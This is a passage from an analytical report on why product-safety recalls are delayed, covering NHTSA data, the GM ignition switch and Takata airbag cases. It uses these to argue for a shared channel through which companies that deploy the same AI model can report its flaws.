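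Jia's three years may be longer or shorter than the time a carmaker knew of a fault without acting. Jia matched complaints to recalls by manufacturer, model, model year and component, so the first complaint matched to a brake recall might concern an ordinary worn pad, years before the dangerous fault appeared. A carmaker may also hear of a defect from its dealers before any owner writes to NHTSA, in which case Jia's count starts too late.

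The thesis suggests that the content of complaints affects how soon a recall comes. Recalls came sooner when complaints closely matched the defect the carmaker eventually reported, and this effect was stronger when several brands shared the faulty component. They came later when complaints pointed to many different problems. An investigator who receives reports of stalling, warning lights and a smell of petrol has more possibilities to rule out.

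Jia's main measure of a close match is crude, however, because it compares the characters in the two texts and not their meaning. It could miss the link between an owner's complaint that the car died on the motorway and a recall report that describes a cracked fuel pump. The measure also can't be used until the recall report exists. The result is still encouraging for deployers that can narrow down a fault before reporting it, but it does not show how much time a better report would save.

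### Reasons to wait

Some companies delay a recall because they do not yet know the cause of the defect. *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes a behavioural study in which some managers hesitated to recall a product until they clearly understood the root cause, because understanding it can make the recall cheaper. According to Jia, the participants were 167 managers at a large medical device company and 614 people recruited online.

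A carmaker that knows the cause of a defect may be able to recall one month's production instead of three years'. If a supplier made the part, the supplier may hold the records that identify the bad batch. The carmaker then needs the supplier's help to limit the recall, while the two may be arguing over who should pay.

Under NHTSA's regulation, a carmaker's first report needs only the manufacturer's name, the vehicles that may have the defect, and a description of the defect and its risk. The carmaker can add other details once it has confirmed them. A deployer could likewise tell a developer which requests fail before either company knows why.

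A manufacturer can also profit from delaying a recall. In *Before It's Too Late*, Mao, Dong and Lee modelled a manufacturer that chooses both how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall the product. In their model, the manufacturer considers delaying when it notices the defect early, when publicity about a recall would badly hurt sales, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall. Early discovery can favour delay because the manufacturer still has many sales to make.

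In the model, a company that would consider delaying a recall also investigates less. It cuts its effort further when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall, so it can end up investigating its strongest suspicions least. Mao, Dong and Lee found support for the model in data from the car industry. They suggest that regulators could use penalties, disclosure rules and closer supervision, and could also check how much effort a company puts into investigating. If regulators looked only at the time between a confirmed defect and a recall, they would miss a company that had avoided confirming the defect.

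Carmakers may also wait for one another to announce recalls. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and four colleagues, examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 per cent occurred in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and consisted of a leading recall and 7.6 others. The stock market penalty was up to 67 per cent larger for the first company to announce than for those that followed.

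Recalls could cluster by chance, so the researchers used a Hawkes process, in which each event can temporarily raise the chance of another. The results suggest that one carmaker's recall prompts others, and the stock market figures point to a motive. The market also penalised an announcement soon after the first recall less than one near the end of the cluster.

That does not prove that the later companies had already decided on their recalls and were delaying them. One recall may lead other carmakers to check a similar part and find the same fault. A faulty part from a shared supplier would also produce a cluster, since several carmakers might learn of it in the same week. But some clusters had no common part. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) gives an example from August 2017, when Ford recalled cars for leaking fuel tank valves and, within days, Honda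 recalled a fuel tank and Chrysler an oil hose.

Wowak recommends that NHTSA require carmakers to state when they first became aware of a defect, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs and medical devices. The chronologies already contain much of this information, but a single required date would be easier to compare and harder to hide in a long account.

Suppliers have their own reasons to stay silent about defects. Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues (2025), in *Contagion in the Supply Chain*, studied 896 pairs of manufacturers and suppliers affected by 27 large recalls. When a manufacturer's share price fell, its suppliers' share prices fell too, and the fall was larger for suppliers that depended on that manufacturer for more of their revenue. A supplier that warns its biggest customer of a defect may therefore bear both the cost of the part and a fall in its own share price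 if the customer issues a recall.

### What the regulator adds

NHTSA can order a recall but almost never does. By 2011 it had ordered seven, according to GAO. More often, it opens an investigation and the manufacturer then recalls the vehicles itself. NHTSA classes these recalls as "influenced".

In 2025 manufacturers carried out 649 vehicle recalls for safety defects, covering 21.8 million vehicles. NHTSA influenced 86 of these recalls (13 per cent), which covered 12.9 million vehicles (59 per cent). The agency seems to matter most for large recalls, which are also the most expensive for a carmaker to start on its own. The share of vehicles covered by influenced recalls varies a good deal, and was 30 per cent in 2024. The figures don't measure how many of the companies would have acted anyway.

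The discovery-to-recall figures don't include the time it takes to repair cars after a recall is announced. For about a fifth of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, the final remedy took more than two months to become available, and for 41 recalls it took more than a year. The average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 was 73.4 per cent.

Auditors have repeatedly criticised how NHTSA handles information. In 2011 GAO found that the agency had not consistently used its data to learn why owners respond to some recalls better than others. Damavandi and Astvansh cite 2015 and 2023 Department of Transportation audits that found deficiencies in how the agency receives and analyses reports of harm. The auditors had closed all their 2015 recommendations by October 2024, which means they accepted the agency's response but does not show that NHTSA now finds defects sooner.

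### How far to trust the supplier result

Ni and Huang's data come from recall reports, which exclude defects that never led to a recall. If supplier defects are more likely to go unrecalled, perhaps because each company waits for the other to act, the data omit the worst delays and the true difference is larger than the one they measured. The bias could also run the other way, because a carmaker may recall a supplier's part more readily if it hopes to recover the cost, while some of its own faults never lead to a recall.

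Nobody knows how many defects never lead to a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh's data could help identify some of them, because they include investigations that did not end in a recall. The data cover 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. Some of the cars investigated but not recalled may not have been defective. The problem is probably worse where regulation is weaker. Geng and Shi (2024) conclude in *Do multinationals discriminate?* that carmakers in China recall too few vehicles.

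The word "supplier" should also be read with caution, because carmakers wrote the reports that attribute the defects to suppliers. NHTSA requires a carmaker to name the company that made the defective component, which may not be the company that caused the defect. For example, a bracket that a supplier made exactly to the carmaker's drawing can crack because the drawing was wrong. A carmaker with a claim against its supplier also has an interest in how the report describes the fault.

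Recalls attributed to suppliers may take longer partly because long investigations are more likely to end with a supplier's name in the report. A carmaker that wants to blame a supplier may spend months testing parts and exchanging letters before it files, whereas one that quickly accepts responsibility has less to prove. The reported date of discovery can also be too late, since a carmaker that leaves early warnings out of its chronology will appear to have acted quickly.

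Supplier defects may also be harder to diagnose. If carmakers tend to buy complicated electronics and make simpler metal parts themselves, comparing supplier defects with in-house ones partly measures the difference between electronics and metal. It would be fairer to compare similar parts, some bought and some made in-house. Ni and Huang's result is good evidence that recalls attributed to suppliers took longer at six large carmakers, but much weaker evidence that the division of work between companies caused the delay.

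Recall reports seldom include what engineers at the carmaker and its supplier told each other before the recall, but investigators did obtain such evidence in the General Motors ignition switch case.

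## The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt in February 2014, more than ten years after drivers began reporting that a related car's engine cut out when a knee touched the keys. For most of that time, GM's engineers treated stalling and failed airbags as separate problems, although the same ignition switch caused both. One engineer had strengthened the switch for new cars in 2006 but kept its part number, so colleagues looking for the cause did not know that older and newer cars had different switches.

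GM's board asked a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The other main account is a statement of facts, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that GM admitted in a settlement with prosecutors. Most of the dates below come from that statement.

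| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 to early 2002 | Tests by the supplier, Delphi, show that the switch turns too easily |
| 2002 | GM begins selling the Saturn Ion with this switch |
| September 2003 | An Ion driver tells the regulator, NHTSA, about three engine shut-offs |
| July 2004 | An Ion driver dies after her airbags fail to deploy |
| March 2005 | GM closes its first engineering inquiry without changing anything |
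| April 2006 | GM's switch engineer approves a stronger switch under the same part number |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper links the switch to an airbag failure |
| November 2007 | NHTSA decides not to investigate the airbag failures |
| July 2011 | GM's lawyers press its safety investigators to look into the failures |
| Spring 2012 | GM engineers trace the failures to the switch |
| April 2013 | A lawyer suing GM shows that the old and new switches differ |
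| 7 February 2014 | GM announces a recall of about 700,000 cars |

### How the switch disabled the airbags

A spring-loaded pin called the detent plunger holds the ignition switch in position. GM's specification called for a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from "run" to "accessory". Slides by McSwain Engineering (2014), from the record of a House hearing, give 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 Cobalt switch and 17.57 for a new replacement. A force of about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams, would turn the old switch if applied three centimetres from the centre of the lock.

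When the key slipped out of "run", the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the frontal airbags might not deploy in a crash.

### Stalling as an inconvenience

GM knew about the stalls from the start. Its staff experienced them in early cars, as did journalists at the Cobalt's launch, and in June 2005 two GM safety executives found that they could switch off a Cobalt with a knee. According to Valukas, the engineers did not consider the stalls a safety issue. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail too.

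This classification affected whether GM would pay for a repair. GM would have had to recall the cars for a safety defect, but its engineers could weigh the cost of fixing an inconvenience, and they found no "acceptable business case" for changing the switch. They also rejected a new key design that would have cost less than a dollar a car. It had a hole for the key ring instead of a slot, which would have given the hanging keys less leverage. The Cobalt's performance manager argued that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous in itself and that cost should not matter, but he was overruled.

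*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice to dealers that correctly identified the switch's low torque as the cause and warned of a possible "stall". The notice suggested that drivers remove unnecessary items from their key chains. Later that year, GM replaced the notice with a formal bulletin that offered an insert for the key but did not contain the word "stall". According to the statement of facts, a senior manager left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew that customers would use it. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014.

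Misclassification also made the pattern harder to see in NHTSA's records. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes three reports that someone looking only at ignition complaints would have missed. A GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled when his or her knee hit the key holder, and GM filed the report under engine cooling. GM filed a similar report about a Pontiac under electrical faults. NHTSA's contractors filed the September 2003 Ion complaint partly under headlight switches.

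### Missed explanations for the airbag failures

The Cobalt's airbag module recorded the position of the ignition, which gave crash investigators a useful clue. After several fatal crashes, the recorded position was "accessory" or "off". The Ion's module could not record anything after it lost power, so the same fault left no evidence there.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in October 2006, a state trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving. He concluded in his February 2007 report that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and prevented the airbags from deploying. Indiana University researchers investigating the crash for NHTSA suggested the same explanation in April.

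GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007, but categorised the crash as involving none of the components on NHTSA's list. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file without noting the trooper's explanation. One of them noticed the "accessory" reading, but attributed the airbag failure to the long delay between the car's first and final impacts.

That September an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The panel that reviewed the proposal believed the airbags had stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An airbag specialist also argued that the two models had about the same rate of complaints as similar cars. The panel declined to investigate but asked for someone to monitor the problem. The employee given that task left in 2008, and nobody took it over.

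In May 2009 GM received another explanation from the maker of the airbag module, which reported that the ignition had been recorded as "off" during a fatal crash and that this was one of two possible reasons for the airbag failure. NHTSA (2014) found that a supplier's 2009 report had included a diagram showing that the airbags needed the key in "run". GM assigned an investigator to the failures only after its lawyers' meeting in July 2011.

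### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved a version with a longer plunger and a stronger spring. The change added 90 cents to the cost of the part, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). GM normally gave a changed part a new number, but DeGiorgio kept the old one, so nobody could distinguish the two versions without taking them apart.

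The airbag failures seemed to stop after the 2007 model year, which should have helped investigators find what had changed. But the switch had the same part number in the earlier and later cars, so it appeared unchanged and seemed an unlikely explanation for the difference.

One GM engineer suspected a change anyway. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denied making one when asked in 2009. He gave GM's investigator a similar answer in early 2012. He told Valukas's team that he did not remember approving the new switch or deciding to keep the part number.

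In spring 2012 GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical cause. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, so they bought fish scales from a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn it. They returned in May with better equipment and tested several models. Most cars from the 2003 to 2007 model years fell below GM's specification, but those built after some point in 2006 met it. The engineers now had strong evidence that the switch was at fault, but they did not open the old and new versions to see why they differed.

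GM had recorded the change. In a March 2007 note from an inquiry into another problem with the Ion, it wrote that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force the previous April. The airbag investigators did not know about the note. They relied on the part number, much as a deployer may rely on a model name that stays the same through an update.

### The comparison that revealed the change

In March 2010 a 29-year-old woman died when her 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia. Her family sued GM. Their lawyer first suspected the power steering, according to Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that investigates vehicle safety. This was reasonable, because GM had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault nine days before the crash. But the airbag module had recorded the ignition in the "accessory" position, and the lawyer found GM's 2005 bulletin about the switch. He asked whether GM had changed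 the design, and GM denied making any change that affected the torque.

An investigator for the family then took two switches apart and compared them, as the subcommittee's chairman recounts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him x-rays of two switches, one from the crashed car and one from a later Cobalt. The plunger in the crashed car's switch was much shorter. McSwain Engineering's slides give the plunger's height as 3.68 millimetres in a 2005 switch and 5.08 millimetres in a 2008 one.

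DeGiorgio again denied knowing of a change. The next day he took apart an old and a new switch and saw the difference. GM's investigators could have made the same comparison years earlier at almost no cost.

### Another ten months before the recall

GM hired its own expert to examine the switches, and GM's investigator understood that he should wait for the results. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not deploy. The module had recorded that the car was in "accessory" mode. By July, GM's expert had confirmed what the family's investigator had found, and GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million.

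GM did not start its formal recall process until November, after Delphi sent documents confirming the 2006 change. That month GM told NHTSA that in 2012 it had taken an average of 13 days to decide a case once it entered this process. GM took 87 days to decide on the ignition switch.

The hidden part change therefore explains only some of the delay. From spring 2012, GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags and which cars were most likely to have it. According to the statement of facts, their later meetings were about which repair to choose and which cars to recall. Some also wanted a "complete root cause" to explain why newer cars were unaffected. GM could have reported that the older cars were dangerous without that explanation, but it missed NHTSA's five-day reporting deadline by about 20 months.

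The first recall covered the Cobalt and two similar models but left out the Ion, which had the same switch. GM added the Ion and other models later in February, after criticism in the press. The total reached 2.59 million cars, according to Bloomberg (2015). The Inspector General gives a total of 8.7 million, which probably includes GM's later recalls for similar ignition faults.

Estimates of the death toll differ even more. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have contributed to a frontal airbag failure. Its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015. That September, Bloomberg reported at least 124 deaths, while the Associated Press's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* gave at least 169.

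GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case and set aside $575 million for most of the civil lawsuits. Missing the reporting deadline was not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors accused GM of concealing the defect from NHTSA and defrauding customers. They agreed to defer prosecution for three years and had charged no individuals when they announced the settlement.

### What Delphi knew

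Delphi knew before production began that the switch did not meet GM's specification. Every sample failed its January 2002 tests, according to Fortune (2014). The following month, a Delphi engineer told DeGiorgio that the torque was as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* reports that the engineer also warned that a repair could cause cracked parts, early wear and electrical problems. DeGiorgio, who signed one email "tired of the switch from hell", told Delphi to leave the switch alone if raising the torque would "destroy" it.

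Delphi found the fault and reported it to the person responsible, who accepted the part anyway. Four years later, Delphi made the stronger version he asked for. It is less clear whether Delphi questioned the unchanged part number or knew about the airbag failures. WBOI (2014) reports that Valukas had limited access to Delphi's records and could not interview its employees.

Delphi also seems to have known little about GM's recall plans. On 17 December 2013 a GM committee put off its decision on a recall. The next day, according to emails reported by Michigan Public (2014), a GM contractor ordered so many parts that someone at Delphi asked whether the order was firm. Valukas's investigation had not found these emails.

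When General Motors (2014) extended the recall to the Ion, it told NHTSA that the switch's torque "may not meet General Motors' specification". The statement is accurate, but someone who read only that letter could easily conclude that the supplier had delivered a bad part without GM's knowledge. Ni and Huang's comparison of supplier and carmaker defects depends on recall reports like this one.

### Disagreements over blame

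Valukas blamed individual errors, poor management and confusing committees, and his report did not find a cover-up. Prosecutors, however, say GM began concealing a known safety defect in spring 2012. The two accounts are partly compatible, since staff who had failed to understand the problem for years could still have hidden it later. But the decision to remove "stall" from the 2005 bulletin shows that at least one manager was already trying to keep NHTSA from noticing the problem.

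The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of building a defence against criminal charges. It argued that GM's top management had long regarded stalling as a safety defect. The group's separate *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cited more than 300 safety recalls for stalling and a court case on the subject that GM had lost. Valukas also chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, so he was not a complete outsider (Insurance Journal, 2014). However, NHTSA had agreed with GM in 2005 that stalls were not always safety defects, so some engineers may honestly have believed that this one was not.

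NHTSA first defended itself by saying that it had examined the airbag failures several times without finding enough evidence of a defect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff disagreed in a September 2014 report, which found that the agency had enough information by 2007, and the subcommittee's chairman said that GM and NHTSA "both share culpability" (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014).

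In an internal review the following year, NHTSA accepted more of the blame and described mistakes that had contributed to the delay, according to Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015). Its administrator, Mark Rosekind, said that staff had not fully understood airbag technology and had seldom challenged what carmakers told them. Safety Research & Strategies' *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"* argues that the review is too mild and that NHTSA's investigators routinely reject findings from outside the agency and the industry. The Inspector General's audit suggests that the problem in the trooper's case was more basic, because the staff who read his report did not know enough about airbags to recognise its importance. NHTSA had his explanation more than six years before the recall.

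## Takata airbag inflators

Carmakers that bought airbag inflators from Takata, a Japanese supplier, had a harder time finding the defect than GM, which could have found the change to its ignition switch by taking apart two parts it already had. More than a dozen carmakers used Takata's inflators, which burst rarely and usually after years on the road, and most of the test data came from Takata. The first known rupture was in 2003, and an investigation commissioned jointly by ten carmakers established the cause in 2016.

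### How the propellant degraded

An inflator is a metal canister containing propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas. In the defective inflators the propellant burned too quickly, and the pressure broke the canister into hot fragments that flew into the car. About one in ten of the drivers whose inflators ruptured had died by October 2015, according to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order*.

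Takata's propellant was ammonium nitrate, which allowed smaller and cheaper inflators than the propellant it replaced. Takata used a modified form that was supposed to be stable, and pressed it into wafers and tablets. Ammonium nitrate absorbs water, but the recalled inflators contained no drying agent (desiccant).

Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), which came out of the carmakers' joint investigation, found that humid air leaked past the seals. As the car heated and cooled, moisture moved in and out of the propellant. The wafers slowly swelled and developed connected pores, although the chemical itself did not change. When the airbag fired, hot gas could enter the pores and ignite the wafers from within as well as on the surface.

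The effect on pressure follows from the usual formula for the burning rate of a propellant:

r = aPⁿ

Here r is the burning rate, P is the pressure, a is a constant, and n describes how strongly the rate responds to pressure. For new propellant near the top of its normal pressure range, n is about 0.5, so doubling the pressure increases the burning rate by about 41 per cent. In Orbital ATK's model, raising n to 0.8 was enough to burst the inflator. At that value, doubling the pressure increases the burning rate by about 74 per cent, which produces more gas and raises the pressure again. The canister ruptures when gas forms faster than the vents can release it.

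This damage took years to develop, so tests on new inflators could not reveal it.

### One manufacturing explanation after another

The first known rupture was in a BMW in Switzerland. Takata blamed excess propellant and called it an isolated event, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. In 2004 an inflator ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Takata again suspected too much propellant, or else a bad seal, and Honda says Takata assured it that the case was an anomaly.

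Three more inflators ruptured in the first half of 2007, all in 2001 Honda Civics. Takata had assembled all three within about two weeks in the autumn of 2000, so a bad batch was a reasonable guess. Takata gave Honda this explanation in September 2007, but further tests were inconclusive. After a fourth rupture, Honda recalled 3,940 cars in November 2008.

| Takata's explanation | What the carmakers did | What overtook the explanation |
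|---|---|---|
| Too much propellant, or a bad seal | No recall | Three Civics ruptured in 2007 |
| Damp propellant from a few weeks in 2000 | Honda recalled 3,940 cars in November 2008 | Inflators from outside that period failed |
| Low-density tablets from one press, up to February 2001 | Honda recalled about 440,000 cars in July 2009 | Some later tablets also had low density |
| Low-density tablets from that press, whatever their date | Honda widened the recall in February 2010 | Driver's inflators ruptured in cars from 2005 and 2006 |
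| Two factory errors affecting passenger inflators | Five carmakers began recalls in April 2013 | Passenger inflators outside the recalls ruptured in Florida and Puerto Rico |
| Humidity, possibly combined with manufacturing faults | Nine carmakers began regional campaigns in June 2014 | A driver's inflator ruptured outside the region |

One of the two factory errors of 2013 was in Washington state, where an operator had switched off the function that rejected badly pressed tablets. The other was in Mexico, where some tablets may have been exposed to moisture.

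A recall limited to certain batches also depends on accurate records. In 2011 Honda could not trace about 2,400 replacement inflators and had to recall 833,277 cars, about 350 for each missing inflator, to be sure of finding them. In June 2014 Takata told carmakers that its records were incomplete and that it could not always tell which lot of propellant was in an inflator.

At least one Takata director believed that a recall's scope had been set dishonestly. In early 2013 a colleague asked him to explain to a carmaker which vehicles the recall covered. He refused, and Takata sent someone else to the meeting. In notes that the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff published in 2016, he called the basis for the limit "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records".

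Takata had most of the right explanation by 2007. It theorized that moisture and repeated heating could make the propellant less dense and cause it to burn too fast. But it assumed that the moisture had entered at the factory, which would limit the problem to certain batches. In an October 2006 patent application, Takata had said that moisture could also enter once the inflator was in a car, which would make every inflator of that design suspect.

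### How long each carmaker took

For more than four years after its first recall, Honda was the only carmaker recalling cars for the defect. Takata had told NHTSA that no other carmaker had received the same or substantially similar inflators. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2009, but only into the timing and scope of Honda's recalls, and closed it six months later without finding fault.

| Carmaker | First recall or regional campaign | Time since the first known rupture | Time since Honda's first recall |
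|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | November 2008 | About 5 years | – |
| BMW, Mazda, Nissan, Toyota | April 2013 | About 10 years | 4 years 5 months |
| Chrysler, Ford, Mitsubishi, Subaru | June 2014 | About 11 years | 5 years 7 months |
| General Motors | By October 2014 | About 11 years | Up to 5 years 11 months |
| Daimler | May or June 2015 | About 12 years | About 6½ years |

BMW's delay is the most striking because the 2003 rupture was in one of its own cars. General Motors' entry into the wider recalls is hard to date. The company recalled some cars in 2013 and 2014 for separate faults in inflators that Takata made only for GM, but by October 2014 NHTSA also listed it among the carmakers in the wider recalls.

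The June 2014 campaigns covered Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, where the air is hot and humid. On 18 November 2014, after the rupture outside that region, NHTSA demanded nationwide action on driver's airbags. Takata replied on 2 December that the evidence did not support nationwide action. BMW, Chrysler, Ford, Honda and Mazda took it anyway, starting that month. Takata relented on 18 May 2015 and filed four defect reports, which it estimated covered nearly 34 million driver's and passenger's inflators.

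### Why one buyer could not settle the cause

By the end of October 2015, NHTSA had confirmed 99 US ruptures that had allegedly killed or injured someone, and about 23 million inflators were under recall. Most inflators never fire, so a carmaker could have a serious defect in its cars and hear of no accidents. Even for Honda, the 2004 rupture was easy to overlook, because the early warning report about it was one of 245 that year on incidents involving death or injury.

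Laboratory tests produce more failures because every inflator is fired, but they could still mislead a carmaker that tested only its own inflators. Orbital ATK reported results for one inflator design used in several car models. In one model, 188 of 6,452 inflators failed (2.9 per cent). In another, none of 9,264 failed, although about 270 would have at the first model's rate. The inflators differed in age, and some cars get hotter than others. The second model's maker could have carefully tested thousands of inflators and concluded that the design was sound.

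For a closely related inflator, the failure rate in one car model was 14 in 30,190. At that rate, a carmaker would need to fire about 6,500 inflators to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Failure rates also varied by county. In one car model, 8.3 per cent of the inflators from Miami-Dade County failed, compared with 1.6 per cent of those from Duval County in north Florida.

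A deployer whose customers seldom trigger a fault in a shared AI model is in much the same position, which is one argument for pooling flaw reports.

Carmakers made some progress on their own. Toyota tested inflators from recalled cars and found that some were not airtight, which led it to recall about 637,000 more US vehicles in May 2015. Several other carmakers also ran tests. In November 2015, NHTSA wrote that these separate efforts had largely confirmed the patterns in Takata's results, but that none had found the root cause.

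### Takata's false test reports

Carmakers set safety requirements for the inflators, and Takata tested whether the inflators met them. It sent carmakers one report on the design, another on samples from the production line, and often the results of regular checks after that. Carmakers typically required a passing production report before Takata could start supplying them.

In the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, Takata admitted giving carmakers false data from about 2000 to 2015. Some inflators had missed the carmakers' specifications or ruptured in tests. Three executives routinely discussed inventing, altering or removing results, which they called "XX-ing" the data. In June 2005 one of them wrote that they had no choice but to manipulate the data and needed to "cross the bridge together". Senior executives knew of some of the falsification by 2009, but Takata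 did not discipline anyone until 2015.

Takata also withheld test results, including ruptures, after inflators had begun to burst in customers' cars. By 2010, Honda had recalled cars three times. That year, an internal Takata presentation compared the real results for a new inflator with the better results its Japanese office had reported to Honda. Takata told the Senate staff that this inflator never went into production.

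The Senate staff repeat a more serious allegation from two former employees, who told the New York Times that Takata secretly tested 50 scrapyard inflators after the 2004 rupture, that two cracked, and that executives ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata denies testing any scrapyard inflators that year.

Takata maintains that the falsified data had nothing to do with the recalled defects. The claim has some merit, because accurate data from tests of new inflators would not have shown the effects of years of humidity. But carmakers that knew of the test ruptures would have had good reason to distrust the design, and to doubt Takata when it blamed a few weeks of bad production. Takata agreed in its plea that, with accurate data, carmakers would have insisted on repairs or refused the inflators.

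### Ten carmakers commission their own tests

In late October 2014, NHTSA urged the affected carmakers to run their own tests in addition to Takata's. That December, BMW, Fiat Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota formed the Independent Testing Coalition. They appointed a former acting head of NHTSA to run the project, and in February 2015 they hired Orbital ATK, an aerospace company that had expertise in propellants but no longer worked on inflators.

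Orbital ATK's investigation took 13 months and more than 20,000 hours of work, and used over 2,000 inflators, parts and material samples. Its engineers drew a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and worked through more than 50 entries. For example, they ruled out weak canisters because every rupture they examined followed a kind of pressure rise that never occurred in a normal firing. They checked each conclusion against statistics, computer models and laboratory experiments, including x-ray films of inflators firing.

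Fortune (2016) reported the coalition's findings in February 2016. A rupture required three conditions together:

- ammonium nitrate propellant without a desiccant
- long exposure to repeated high temperatures in the presence of moisture
- an inflator that did not keep moisture out in humid conditions

The model of car affected the risk but was not itself a cause. Orbital ATK concentrated on ageing and design, so it did not rule out a role for Takata's factory errors, which may have made some inflators fail sooner. But those errors could not be the whole explanation, because inflators that appeared to meet Takata's specifications had also ruptured after years in hot, humid places.

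The Independent Testing Coalition calls itself the first to deliver a definitive root cause, but by May 2015 Fraunhofer ICT, a German institute working for Takata, had already suggested that long exposure to humidity and changing temperatures made the propellant porous. Orbital ATK went further by identifying the necessary conditions and ruling out the alternatives. It could also compare one inflator design across many car models, using data from all ten carmakers.

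The coalition still needed Takata, which supplied drawings, inflators and its main database of test results. Orbital ATK says it independently verified the data behind its main conclusions. By then NHTSA had also ordered Takata to preserve the inflators recovered from recalled cars and to let carmakers apply for some to test.

### The 2015 orders

On 3 November 2015, before the coalition had found the cause, NHTSA ordered twelve carmakers to coordinate their repairs, while admitting that it was "unknown when, or if, root cause will ever be definitively determined". About 19 million vehicles were then under recall. The carmakers had to repair the most dangerous ones first, judged by the inflator's age, its position in the car and the local humidity. The target was to finish most of the repairs by the end of 2017.

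Takata alone would have needed at least 27 months to make enough replacement inflators for the United States, so the carmakers turned to its competitors, which were due to supply about 70 per cent of replacements in October 2015. Meanwhile, some carmakers fitted new Takata inflators of the same faulty design. These were safer than the old ones because the propellant was fresh, but the carmakers would have to replace them by the end of 2019.

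A separate order that day imposed a $200 million penalty on Takata and made it phase out the propellant. It also set deadlines for recalling other inflators with the suspect propellant unless they proved safe, according to the Department of Transportation. This reversed the earlier approach, in which an inflator stayed in use until someone linked it to a bad batch. In May 2016 Takata agreed to recall all its remaining US frontal inflators that used ammonium nitrate without a desiccant, although AftermarketNews reported that Takata knew of no ruptures among them.

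Honda's first recall covered fewer than 4,000 cars. By January 2017 the recalls covered 46 million inflators in 29 million US vehicles, and NHTSA expected them to reach as many as 69 million inflators in 42 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2017).

### What the carmakers knew

Takata's plea agreement describes the carmakers as victims of fraud and awards them $850 million of the $1 billion that Takata agreed to pay. People injured by the inflators were to receive $125 million. But the agreement was between Takata and the prosecutors, and it covered what Takata had done, not what each carmaker knew or should have worked out for itself.

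The dispute is mainly about Honda. *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015), from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, accuses Honda, along with Takata, of misleading NHTSA in 2009 and diverting attention from the propellant. NHTSA concluded in 2010 that Honda's recalls were timely, but it was relying on what the two companies had told it.

By mid-2007, Honda knew of four ruptures in its own cars. According to media reports, it settled with the victims of the three that happened that year. Honda waited 14 months after hearing Takata's first batch theory before recalling any cars. NHTSA later fined Honda $70 million for failing to submit early warning reports and warranty claims. This doesn't prove that Honda knew the propellant itself was at fault. Takata was still sending Honda false test results in 2010, which it would have had less reason to do if Honda already knew.

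## How reports reach AI developers, and proposals for a shared channel

Companies that build on the same AI model have no arrangement like the one ten carmakers eventually made to pool their tests of Takata's airbag inflators. Each company reports faults to the developer separately, if at all, and often through a channel meant for something else.

### Support tickets, feedback buttons and bug bounties

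A deployer with a paid account can open a support ticket, and a large customer may have an account manager who takes complaints to the engineers. These routes work best for problems that affect one customer, such as a billing error. If a shop reports that the model falsely promised a refund, the person who answers the ticket may have no way of knowing that other shops have reported the same thing.

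Chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the shop's customers use the shop's own assistant, so their ratings go to the shop. Forwarding the ratings to the developer would not help much, because a rating doesn't include the thirty-day rule that made the answer wrong.

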